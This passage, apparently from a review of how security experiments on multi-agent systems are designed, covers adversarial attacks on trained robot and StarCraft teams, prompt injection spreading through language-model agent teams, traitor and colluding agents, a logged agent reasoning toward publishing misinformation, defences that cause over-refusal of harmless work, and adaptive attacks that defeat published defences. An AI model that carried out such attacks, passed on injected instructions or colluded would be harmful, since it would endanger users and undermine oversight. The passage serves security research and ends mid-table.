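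Both successful attacks changed a document whose payment instructions the user had told the agent to follow. The agent had used a feature that lets a program declare untrusted data acceptable. Without that feature the attacks failed, but so did some legitimate tasks, because they also required the agent to act on a file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that several independently built systems fail on much the same cases, and suggest that this is a limit of information-flow defences in general.

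This kind of defence works best when the harm comes from an action that software can recognise, such as a transfer to the wrong account. It protects less well against harmful text. An attacker can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary without breaking any rule about tools, and a manager who relies on that summary may make a bad decision.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against asking a language model to write them for each task, because the system would then enforce rules that might be wrong. A company can write a few fixed rules for payments by hand, but writing them for an assistant that might receive any request is much harder.

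## Experiments with trained teams in simulators

Rules about payments and emails are of little use to a team of trained robots, where the harm may come from a robot that turns left instead of right. Researchers who study such teams usually measure the harm directly, by attacking the team in a simulator. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Train a team on a game or control task, then freeze its policies.
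2. Let an attacker alter the observations, actions or messages of one or more agents, usually within a budget ε that limits the size of each change.
3. Run many episodes with the attack and many without it.
4. Compare the team's rewards.

If J(ε) is the team's average reward when the attacker has budget ε, the damage is J(0) − J(ε). Careful researchers also test the team under random noise of the same size instead of an attack, and measure its average reward N(ε). The difference N(ε) − J(ε) is the part of the damage that comes from the attacker's skill, since noise alone would cause the rest.

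### One StarCraft unit in five

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe their work as the first study of attacks on trained cooperative teams. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small strategy-game battles in which a trained team fights units controlled by the game. Each side had two Stalkers and three Zealots, and the attacker could alter what one of the trained team's Stalkers observed.

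In the first stage of the attack, the attacker used reinforcement learning to find which wrong actions by the victim would hurt the team most. In the second, the attacker changed the numbers the victim observed until the victim chose those actions. The first stage required playing many games with the team but no access to its internals. The second required access to the victim's observations and its policy's weights, so the attack as tested was white-box. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a replica of the victim instead.

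The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The victim walked away from its teammates, hid until they were almost defeated, and then went to be killed.

To see how much skill this took, Lin and colleagues also controlled the victim's actions directly, for 500 games with each method. (The normal win rate in this test was 99.8%.)

| Victim's behaviour | Average reward | Win rate |
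|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action it rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Trained to harm the team | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions account for 8.9 of the 10.6 points of lost reward. The fall to 0% is therefore better evidence of how badly this team copes with any useless member than of the attacker's skill. The result for altering the victim's observations is more informative, because this reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65-point reduction from the best method of controlling the victim outright.

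When a team with a traitor loses, the cause may be how the team was trained rather than the loss of one unit. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a traitor made a team of Marines fail badly, although ten Marines trained to fight eleven win almost every time. Those ten had learned to win while outnumbered, whereas the team with the traitor had presumably learned to rely on every member.

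Researchers still use this design. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new attack on the same map, again with one Stalker as the victim.

### Predicting how the team will fail

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, introduced c-MBA, an attack that uses a model of the environment. They recorded a million steps of play and trained a neural network f to predict the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. At each step, the attacker looks for the small change δ to the victims' observations that brings the predicted next state closest to a chosen failure, such as a robot lying on the ground:

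minimise d( f(s, π(s + δ)), s_fail ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two states. The attacker needs the trained policies π to work out how the agents will react. The predictions can be rough, since in one task a network trained on 200,000 steps did about as well as one trained on a million.

In a task where four agents each control one leg of a simulated walking robot, the c-MBA attack with a budget of 0.05 reduced the reward by 66% more than an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack, and about six times as much as normally distributed noise did. Its advantage was much smaller in a simpler task with moving particles, where an attack on two agents did only slightly better than noise.

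Pham and colleagues call the earlier method impractical because the attacker has to practise, which may require full control of the agents. But they collected part of their own data by making the agents act at random, which also requires similar control.

Their attacker also lacks an obvious real-world counterpart. In most of their tasks, the "agents" are legs or joints of a single robot. An attacker who can alter what one leg senses probably also has access to the computer that runs the others. The experiments are still a reasonable test of coordination between separate policies, but the threat setting needs justification beyond the choice of task.

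### An attacker who sees only observations

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop most of these assumptions. They point out that stealing a company's policy weights would already count as a successful attack. Their attacker can collect and slightly alter the observations of deployed agents, but it cannot see the agents' actions, rewards or weights, or practise in their environment.

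The attack relies on the fact that teammates need consistent views of the world. If two hunters must surround a moving target and each sees it in a different place, they will fail even if each acts sensibly on what it sees. In the version called Align, a neural network f learns to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from the observations o₋ᵢ of the other agents. Its average error,

J(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ )²,

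is low when the n agents' views agree. The attacker then makes changes of at most ε to each observed number so as to increase this error. A second version, Hadamard, does not read the observations at all. It adds a fixed pattern that pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions.

Andam and colleagues tested both on 22 tasks from three benchmarks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in which four robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles with teams of 5, 10 or 27. They ran 50 episodes per setting. For comparison, they used a white-box attack and several kinds of random noise, and reported only the most damaging noise, which makes it a demanding baseline.

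Align lowered rewards in all three benchmarks. It did much more damage in food-gathering tasks where all the agents had to surround the food together than in otherwise identical tasks without that requirement. This fits the idea that the attack works by disrupting coordination. Hadamard matched or beat Align in most tasks where agents saw only their surroundings, but in several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than noise. Align remained strong when the attacker altered the observations of only half the team.

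Measuring only reward can miss part of an attack's harm. Some of the food-gathering teams took much longer to finish under attack, up to 227% longer. In a warehouse, a delay like that could be expensive even if every order eventually shipped.

The main experiments used 5,000 recorded steps. In a separate test, 1,000 steps worked about as well as 100,000. Andam and colleagues contrast this with the millions of steps that earlier methods needed, though c-MBA had worked with 200,000 in one task. The reduction is still large, and it would give a defender less time to notice the attacker listening.

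| Attack | Preparation | Needs policy weights | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Many practice games | Yes | One unit's observations |
| c-MBA | 200,000 to 1 million recorded steps | Yes | Observations of one or more agents |
| Align | 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps | No | Observations of all or some agents |
| Hadamard | None | No | Observations of all or some agents |

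### Whether fewer assumptions make an attack more plausible

Andam and colleagues argue that an attack is generally more plausible the less it assumes about the attacker. This is reasonable because the probability that conditions A and B both hold is at most the probability that A holds, so an attack that requires only A is at least as plausible as one that requires both.

However, this reasoning compares an attack only with a version of the same attack that has an extra requirement. Align removes the need for weights, but in its full form it needs access to every agent's observations, whereas Lin and colleagues' attacker needs access to one agent's. Lin and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that an attacker may get into one node of a distributed system but not all of them. Which attack is more plausible depends on whether weights are harder to obtain than access to the rest of the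 team, and researchers cannot determine that in a simulator.

Andam and colleagues describe the attacker in Hadamard as having no access to observations, actions or weights, but it can still write into the observations of every agent it targets. In a warehouse, such an attacker could perhaps show the robots a wall that isn't there, or make them all stop. Keeping the changes small makes sense only if something would detect large ones, and Andam and colleagues leave detection to future work, along with deployment in real settings.

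To give the kind of motivating example Gilmer and colleagues ask for, a paper would have to explain how an attacker could alter sensor readings without being able to read them. Radio interference might allow this, but it would be unlikely to produce such a precise pattern.

### Whether the games are plausible

A realistic attacker is not enough if the game rewards behaviour that fails elsewhere. *SMACv2* (2022), which proposes an improved version of the StarCraft challenge, tested this by training units that could not see the battle and received only their identity and the time elapsed. They still won often on several maps, including two of the six that Andam and colleagues later used, although units that could see the battle did much better on those two.

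No attack on observations can affect a policy that ignores them. If units can succeed on a simulator map by following a memorised routine, a defence could look good there by teaching them that routine. The same defence would be useless in a warehouse where orders and obstacles change every day.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) argues that benchmarks need more randomness because the real world is messy and agents see it through noisy sensors. Its modified StarCraft challenge randomises the starting positions and reverses the sign of observed values with a set probability. Attack tests in the original game, which lacks these changes, could overstate or understate the danger. A team trained only with perfect sensors may be unusually easy to disrupt, but noisy sensors also make small malicious changes harder to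 spot.

### A message filter and an attacker who adapts

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied attacks on messages and a defence against them. A compromised agent continues to act normally but alters the messages it sends, having learned which alterations harm the team most. Xue and colleagues chose a black-box attacker because they considered white-box access too idealistic. One part of their defensive filter flags suspicious messages, and the other tries to restore the original content.

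The defence was tested in stages. In one task, three hunters on a small grid must catch prey that takes two of them to catch. The task has two versions, only one of which penalises failed attempts.

| Stage | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trains against the undefended team | Reward falls by 40% | Reward falls by 33% |
| Filter trains against that attacker | Reward returns to near normal | Reward returns to near normal |
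| Attacker retrains against the finished filter | Reward falls by about 30% | Reward falls by about 20% |

Had Xue and colleagues stopped after the second stage, they would have reported an almost complete defence. But the filter had learned to counter only one attacker, which was not necessarily strong, because they stopped training it once the team's reward had fallen to a preset level. They saw a similar fall in StarCraft when the attacker adapted, and concluded that a single filter is brittle.

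The proposed remedy uses the same max-min idea as other game-theoretic defences. In each round, a new attacker trains against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter trains against the current mixture of attackers. With one compromised agent, the resulting mixture of filters yielded between 2% and 11% more reward than a single filter in the hunting and StarCraft tasks. The gain was consistent but modest compared with the loss caused by the adaptive attacker.

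The experiments also assume that compromised agents do not communicate or cooperate with one another. When two agents in a team of four were compromised, the filter still restored coordination, though it needed much more training. Two colluding agents could send false messages that agree with each other, which might be harder to detect.

### Whether robustness carries over

Each of these experiments covers a few kinds of attack, but *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares many more. Li and colleagues measured each trained team 27 times: once undisturbed, 13 times under different disturbances, and 13 times while recovering from them. The disturbances affected observations, actions or the environment, and ranged from random noise to attackers trained to do the most harm.

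Some researchers distinguish robustness, which is how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. To measure resilience, they start a new episode from the state in which the disturbance left the team and let it continue undisturbed. Some teams were good at one and poor at the other. For example, a swarm of drones might hold its formation in a steady wind but never regain it after one strong gust. A test that measures reward only during the disturbance would not detect this failure to recover.

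Li and colleagues report that robustness to one kind of disturbance often fails to carry over to another, based on correlations that were much weaker between kinds than within each kind. They call the kinds uncorrelated, which slightly overstates the result, since a significantly lower correlation need not be zero. The ranking of the three training algorithms also depended on the disturbance. One coped best with disturbed actions, while the other two did better with disturbed observations.

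Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to the whole team. The evidence for this is weaker because the statistical result is less clear and the disturbances differed in size as well as scope. The budget was 0.2 when a single agent was disturbed and 0.1 per agent when all were, so some of the difference could be due to size.

Li and colleagues trained separate teams for each of the 18 tasks, so their study does not show whether a team's robustness carries over to another task. They did find that advice about training often fails to carry over. Letting all agents share one neural network is standard practice, but in extra tests on three popular benchmarks it helped only in StarCraft. In the main tasks, which use models of real robots and data from real traffic and power grids, it often made teams less robust. One likely reason is that junctions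 in a road network need different strategies, while identical StarCraft soldiers can use the same one.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by 35% on average without any special defence. When a new defence beats an ordinary team by less than that, a reader should check whether the researchers tuned the ordinary team just as carefully.

### What a simulated attack can establish

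Researchers can establish causes more easily in a simulator. They can run the same frozen team from the same starting positions with and without the attack, so they know what made the reward fall. This is harder in a real warehouse, where a slow day could have many causes.

Researchers can also vary how much an attack changes the victim's observations, although different papers measure this differently. Lin and colleagues add up the changes to all 96 numbers that the victim observes, each of which ranges from −1 to 1, and report an average total of 8.3. That could mean a change of 0.09 to every number or of 1.7 to five of them. The small changes might pass for sensor noise, while a check for impossible readings would easily catch the large ones. Andam and colleagues limit the change to each number, so a budget of 0.1 permits a total of 28.5 in their largest StarCraft task, where each unit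 observes 285 numbers.

Games are easy to repeat in a simulator, but researchers also have to repeat the training. If a team loses all of 100 games, its true win rate is probably below 3%, but another training run might produce a more robust team. Xue and colleagues trained five times, which was not always enough. In their harder traffic task, the success rate was 88.8% ± 7.3 under attack and 93.2% ± 8.1 with the filter, so the filter's benefit there could be due to chance.

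Researchers also have to keep the attackers used in testing separate from those used in training. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its test attackers from independent random starting points, so the defended teams have not met them before. Many studies are still hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for such tests, describes the field as fragmented by custom code and inconsistent procedures, and offers standard tests covering several budgets and random seeds.

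Tests on physical robots can show whether an effect found in a simulator also occurs outside it. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to flip bits in robots' messages, using recordings of the team's observations, messages and actions. The attack reduced rewards by 465% more than a baseline in simulation and by 201% more than random flipping on a swarm of physical robots. Percentages this large depend on how the researchers scale the reward, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The experiment shows that the attack can work on physical robots, but it doesn't test how hard it would be to intercept the team's communications, because Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already done so.

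The expected loss from an attack is roughly

P(someone tries) × P(they gain the access needed) × loss once they have it.

A simulator experiment estimates only the last factor, in game points or simulated reward. Researchers give the attacker access when they write the threat model, and a simulated attacker has no costs, no fear of arrest and no easier way to make money. If 1% of attempts to enter a warehouse's control network succeed, the access term is 0.01 whether the attack that follows needs a million recorded steps or a thousand. Estimating that figure requires inspecting the network, and estimating how many people would try requires evidence about what they would gain.

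## Experiments with language-model teams in invented scenarios

Unlike a team trained in a simulator, language-model agents have no reward that an attack can lower, so researchers have to write a scenario in which harm can be measured. They decide what each agent does, which agents can talk to each other, where the attack enters and what counts as harm. Any of these decisions can change the attack success rate as much as switching to a different model.

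### How researchers build a scenario

Most tests of this kind have five parts:

- Roles. Each agent gets a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe its job. In the trading scenario of *WeClawArena* (2026), for instance, a coordinator gathers the members' views and may finalise a decision only after a tool has recorded enough votes.
- Message routes. In a star, every message passes through a central agent. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. In a mesh, agents write to one another directly.
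- Tools. These are usually imitations, such as a function that reports a successful social media post without posting anything.
- An inserted attack. Researchers place it in the user's request, a tool's output, a message between agents or an agent's system prompt.
- A scoring rule. It defines which action or output counts as a success for the attacker, and often how to score the team's ordinary work.

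### A malicious message in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They modelled it on a published research system but gave an AI manager the supervisory role a human researcher would normally have. Each run began with an ordinary research assignment. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a message meant to make the laboratory's robot mix explosive chemicals. They never sent it directly to the manager or to the engineer agent that controlled the robot, so it could do damage only if other agents passed the instruction on.

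The experiments covered five OpenAI models, each with no defence and with four different ones. Two defences were warnings in the system prompt. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to act against the spread of such messages. The other two defences gave agents a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. In one memory the agent refused the message, and in the other it also alerted colleagues. Each combination of model and defence had 36 runs, three for each of 12 malicious messages.

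| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 of 180 (76.7%) | 87.1% |
| Warning to beware | 157 of 180 (87.2%) | 52.3% |
| Warning to act against the spread | 158 of 180 (87.8%) | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 150 of 180 (83.3%) | 87.5% |
| Memory of alerting colleagues | 162 of 180 (90.0%) | 87.6% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which agents with realistic message histories received odd but harmless instructions. The warnings made them refuse many of these. With the newest version of GPT-4o in the study, either warning raised the share of runs without an explosion from 80.6% to 100%. But the warnings also had a drawback that only the separate experiment could detect. One cut the share of harmless instructions that the agents accepted from 91.7% to 26.1%, and the other cut it to 16.7%.

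The false memories did not lower the average acceptance rate, so only the warnings showed a trade-off in these results, although the title suggests that security always reduces cooperation. Peigné et al. call the memory of alerting colleagues the most reliable defence, but it beat the stronger warning by only four runs in 180. The perfect scores are also uncertain. A defence with no failures in 36 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 8%, and these runs were not fully independent because they reused the same 12 messages.

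### Access that the attacker did not have to earn

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied teams of two agents, a planner that divides up the task and an executor that uses the tools. They adapted 84 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, wrote 120 malicious ones, and combined them into 1,680 attacks on agents doing ordinary work. In one test, GPT-5-mini was the planner and GPT-5-nano the executor. Attacks aimed at a harmful action succeeded 82.0% of the time when the attacker's text was in the planner's first input, 60.6% when it was in the planner's instructions to the executor, and 76.1% when it was in the executor's report back.

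Dong and colleagues conclude that the planner is the more damaging target, because its mistakes affect every later step. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but when the attacker rewrote the system prompts of Gemini models, harmful attacks succeeded about 85% of the time whichever agent was the target.

The attacker in these tests can edit messages between agents or rewrite their system prompts, but Dong and colleagues do not test how it would gain that access. An attacker who can rewrite a system prompt or change every agent's memory has probably already broken into the company's software, so a high success rate mostly confirms that the model follows its instructions.

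Even the comparison between planner and executor depends on how easily an attacker can reach each one. The ratio of 82.0 to 76.1 is about 1.08, so an attacker who is more than 1.08 times as likely to reach the executor's report as the planner's input would do better to attack the report. Such a difference in access is quite plausible, since text from web pages and emails enters this kind of team through the executor's tools.

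Researchers can at least state their assumption about the attacker's access and make it easy to change. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents software that adds attacks to existing test environments. The tester specifies which component the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. The software then inserts malicious content only through that component. Boisvert and colleagues used it on single agents, but the same three settings would suit a team.

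In simulated customer service tasks, a malicious user obtained an unauthorised refund in 2.7% of attempts, while an attack through a malicious product catalogue extracted the customer's personal details in 39.1%. The two attacks differed in the attacker's position, method and goal, so the comparison does not show which of these affected the success rate.

### Ordering an agent to betray its team

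*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests ten language models in five invented scenarios, set in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each scenario has a team of four agents, 20 harmless tasks and 60 attacks, ten of each of six types. That makes 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks in all.

Three of the six attack types don't require a malicious agent on the team. The attacker puts a malicious instruction in the user's request, puts one in a tool's output, or falsely claims authority when making a request. For the other three, Kavathekar and colleagues changed the system prompts of one or more agents so that they would produce useless or false output, collude, or contradict each other.

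Researchers can learn little about how attackers compromise agents from an agent that follows such orders. They can still use it to study how honest teammates cope, but only if the score depends on what the teammates do. The collusion attacks count as successful when two traitors both use malicious tools that the researchers gave them. The honest agents may be unable to stop this, and the attack can fail simply because a traitor does not follow its orders.

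The result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, both traitors used their malicious tools in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. Neither number measures how well the honest agents resisted.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a traitor that only tried to persuade its teammates. It failed with every model, scenario and layout. In contrast, Peigné and colleagues observed malicious instructions passing through several agents, which reworded them. The two studies used different messages, roles and models, so the failure of one scripted persuader is weak evidence that persuasion cannot work.

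In the laboratory experiment by Peigné and colleagues, every agent started out honest, and the attacker had to win over the first one with a message. The researchers rated each later response on a five-point scale from actively resisting to actively helping the attack, so the experiment measured the corruption of teammates. Researchers who need an agent that is malicious from the start can report how often it followed its malicious instructions, then count only the harm that honest agents went on to cause.

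### Whether the team makes a difference

The most successful attacks in *TAMAS* could also work on a single agent. Averaged over the ten models, false claims of authority succeeded 82% of the time in one layout, and malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 81% of the time in another. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that teams have risks beyond those of their members, but they do not report the obvious comparison, repeating the attacks on one agent that has all the tools. Neither the laboratory experiment nor *PEAR* includes this comparison.

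Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, do include it. They gave three existing sets of harmful requests to a single agent and to various teams built on the same model. The attacker is a malicious user who controls none of the agents. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in four of the arrangements. Each team has a central agent that directs the others.

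| Arrangement | Web browsing (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop use (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One executor, directed step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

Hagag and colleagues compared six such teams with the single agent on each set of tasks. The teams completed a larger share of the harmful tasks in 11 of the 18 comparisons, a smaller share in five and the same share in two. A team can therefore be more or less dangerous than a single agent.

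Part of the explanation may be that each specialist sees only a harmless-looking step, such as a click, and not the harmful purpose. But having specialists to delegate to apparently also made the planning model less cautious. On the browsing tasks, the single agent refused 75% of harmful requests at the planning stage, while the central agent in the team with four specialists refused only 45%, before any specialist had received a step. Hagag and colleagues could detect this drop because they recorded refusals during planning separately from refusals during execution.

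### Harmless work that is missing, too easy or too hard

The desktop results are hard to interpret because GPT-4o could barely do desktop tasks. The single agent completed 2% of 50 harmless tasks, and the teams completed none. A team that cannot do ordinary desktop tasks will not complete many harmful ones either, even if it refuses none of them. The rise from 4.5% to 9.1% is also only two more tasks out of 44.

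Harmless tasks can also be too easy to pass. *TAMAS* scores them by the share of necessary tools that a team uses. Its simulated tool for posting an article returns a success message whatever the article says, so a team could publish nonsense and still get a full score. Programs that check the final result, like those in *PEAR*, are stricter.

Even by the lenient measure, GPT-4o agents that took turns in a fixed order used only 49% of the necessary tools on harmless tasks. A team like this often fails without any attack, so if an attack counts as successful whenever the team fails at its task, someone has to judge whether the traitor caused the failure. It is simpler to run the same task with and without the traitor and compare the failure rates.

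Boisvert and colleagues report an extreme case of a defence that damages ordinary work. They added a second model that aborts the task when it detects unsafe behaviour. For a GPT-4o retail agent, this lowered the attack success rate from 34.8% to 2.0%, but the share of tasks completed when the agent was not under attack also fell, from 51.3% to 15.9%. For a Claude 3.5 Sonnet airline agent, that share fell only from 44.0% to 43.3%. The damage a defence does to ordinary work in one setting therefore does not reliably predict the damage it does in another.

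The harmless tasks used to test a defence also have to resemble whatever it blocks. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that a short warning made agents almost immune to messages designed to spread through a team. The warning held up against more than 150 messages evolved to beat it, though only on one model. It tells agents to refuse any request that they are also asked to pass on. Managers often make such requests ("check your stock and ask the next depot to do the same"), so a fair test would include many of them.

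### One message layout standing for all

Peigné and colleagues tested one laboratory, and Dong and colleagues tested one arrangement of planner and executor. Kavathekar and colleagues used three layouts and two software packages for building agent teams, AutoGen and CrewAI. Their results show that generalising from one layout is risky.

AutoGen and CrewAI can both make agents work in a fixed order. With GPT-4o, malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 92% of the time in AutoGen's fixed-order teams and 22% in CrewAI's. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the rates were 88% and 2%. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI teams are safer because the software assigns tasks to agents in advance. A finding about fixed-order teams based on either package alone would have been misleading.

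Hagag and colleagues tested 13 arrangements of agents, varying their roles, message routes and memory. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, which has the same title as their paper, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, they add that the safest arrangement in one environment was the riskiest in another. An average over arrangements would hide this, so researchers should report the results for each one separately.

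Attacks should also be tested on teams with different memory setups. Dong and colleagues found that a team with GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor completed 85.2% of harmless tasks when both agents remembered earlier steps, 86.6% when only the planner did and 69.5% when neither did. They ran their attacks only on teams in which both agents had memory. A company might remove the executor's memory to save money. These results suggest that the team would still complete ordinary tasks about as often, but they don't show whether it would become easier to attack.

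### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of conversations between agents takes a lot of work, so researchers often have a language model score them. Peigné and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether the agents' code would start the explosive reaction and whether an agent had accepted a harmless request. They report no human check of these decisions, and most of the agents were also versions of GPT-4o.

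Kavathekar and colleagues checked their judge, also GPT-4o, by labelling 140 logs themselves. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 100% only if the judge finds every case of a given kind and raises no false alarms. The average was 89%. It was 100% for malicious instructions in requests and in tool outputs, where a program can confirm which tools the agents used. The judge was least reliable on attacks that involve disagreement or sabotage within a team, scoring 80% for agents that produced useless output and 75% for agents that contradicted each other. It was also told which agents were the traitors, which may have made it more likely to blame them.

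*PEAR* avoids most of these problems by using programs to check for a particular action or piece of private information. This works well for a bank transfer, but a program could not easily recognise a subtly misleading summary.

A reliable judge does not help if the formula that combines its verdicts is a poor one. *TAMAS* computes a safety score from the percentages of attacks that the team refuses at once (A₁), refuses partway through (A₂), attempts without success (A₃) and completes (A₄):

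safety = A₁ + 0.5A₂ − 0.5A₃ − A₄.

Suppose one team never refuses but every attack on it fails, so it scores −50. Another team refuses half the attacks and carries out the other half, so it scores 0. The formula therefore rates the second team as safer, although it does harm half the time and the first team never does. A company deciding which team to deploy would need to see the four percentages themselves.

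### Models that may recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it notices that it is being tested, and invented scenarios contain many clues. Some malicious tools in *TAMAS* have names that reveal their purpose, such as inserting propaganda phrases, and many tools return a single line of confirmation where a real tool would return data.

Sometimes the scenario seems to reveal the outcome that the researchers are looking for. In one published log, a manager agent running on Qwen3-32B noted that the criteria for its final answer called for publishing unverified political news. It recognised the risk of misinformation but reasoned that it might need to go ahead because this was the expected outcome. In another log, the agents were instructed to invent any missing details and never to ask the user for clarification, although asking would be a sensible response to a suspicious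 request.

A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than it would in real work, or it might comply because nothing real is at stake, so the results could be biased in either direction. None of the success rates reported above separates these effects from the model's ordinary behaviour.

Researchers could check for the problem by running each attack twice, once as written and once with neutral tool names and realistic outputs. If the success rate changes, the clues probably matter, but even if it doesn't, the model may still be responding to clues the researchers missed. Existing environments like those Boisvert and colleagues used may look less contrived, but a model could have seen a public benchmark during training.

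The table shows how the four main studies handle the other pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Peigné and colleagues | *TAMAS* | *PEAR* | *DoomArena* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is granted | One message to one agent | Prompts, tools and agents | Messages and system prompts | Granted, but explicit and easy to change |
| An agent has orders to betray | Avoided | Three of six attack types | When the attacker rewrites a system prompt | Avoided in the customer service tests |
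| No single-agent baseline | Missing | Missing | Missing | Tests single agents only |
| Harmless work is missing or too easy | Odd requests, but not the laboratory's output | Counts tools used | Programs check the result | Existing tasks that come with checks |
| One layout stands for all | One | Three, in two packages | One | No team |
| No human check on the judge | None described | 140 logs | Programs do the scoring | Rules define a successful attack |

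### The case for invented scenarios

Despite these pitfalls, invented scenarios have advantages. Nobody could responsibly try the explosion attack in a working laboratory, but Peigné and colleagues ran it 900 times without endangering anyone, and could change the defence while keeping everything else the same. Dong and colleagues openly accept less variety in exchange for tests that others can repeat. There is also little other evidence about teams. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that their experimental evidence came mostly from single agents.

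Invented scenarios can also reveal a mechanism before it causes damage in deployment. One clear example is enough to show that a malicious instruction can spread through a team while agents reword it, and the laboratory experiment provides several. These examples support the claim even though the laboratory is imaginary, because real language models read and rewrote the messages.

This defence holds only if the scenario does not supply the behaviour the experiment is meant to demonstrate. Peigné and colleagues gave the malicious message to one agent and observed what the others did, so their experiment is good evidence that such messages spread between agents. An experiment that orders two agents to collude could show how collusion affects the rest of the team, but it is not evidence that agents would collude without orders.

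The defence also fails for claims about frequency, because the researchers choose the mix of attacks. In the *TAMAS* layout with a central manager, the six attack types succeeded against GPT-4o in 78%, 78%, 38%, 8%, 8% and 2% of cases, an average of about 35%. The average would be 78% with only the two most successful types, and 5% with only collusion and contradiction. Each figure would be correct for its own set of attacks, but none would be an estimate of how often attacks on a real company succeed, which would require data on which attacks the company faces.

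An invented scenario cannot show whether a product is safe, because it leaves out the product's permissions, filters and human approvals.

A mechanism may still depend on circumstances that never occur together outside the experiment. The laboratory had no human supervisor, for example, although the system it was based on did. Researchers can test for this by restoring the missing parts one at a time. If a person had to approve each program before the robot ran it, the explosions might stop while the malicious instruction still spread from agent to agent. The spread would then be a lasting weakness of such teams, while the explosions would have resulted from leaving out the supervisor.

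## Re-tests of published defences and reviews of evaluation practice

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks that test it. If few attacks succeed, the defence may be strong or the attacks may have been weak. Other researchers can find out which by attacking the finished defence with methods designed against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this for 12 published defences of language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

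### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover four approaches. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to make a model produce something its maker forbids.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add or repeat instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
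| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filter suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
| Run a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case, MELON in 95% |

The rows are not a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each original paper's test tasks, and the underlying models differ too.

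In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores its effect on the defended system, and uses the most promising attempts to propose the next text. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways: with gradients, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and with people. They chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence, so not every defence faced all four. Testing only some methods can still refute a claim of robustness, because one successful method shows that the defence can fail.

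The attackers' access varied. In the attacks on filters, the search program received the filter's confidence that a text was malicious, which an outsider may be unable to see. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a program that maximises a score sometimes raises it without achieving the attacker's goal, as happened in one of their experiments.

### From 1% to 99%

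Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a model's input, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both defences on scenarios from AgentDojo. The benchmark's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. The full results show that these figures don't hold for every model. Each cell gives the static attack's success rate, followed by the adaptive attack's.

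| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
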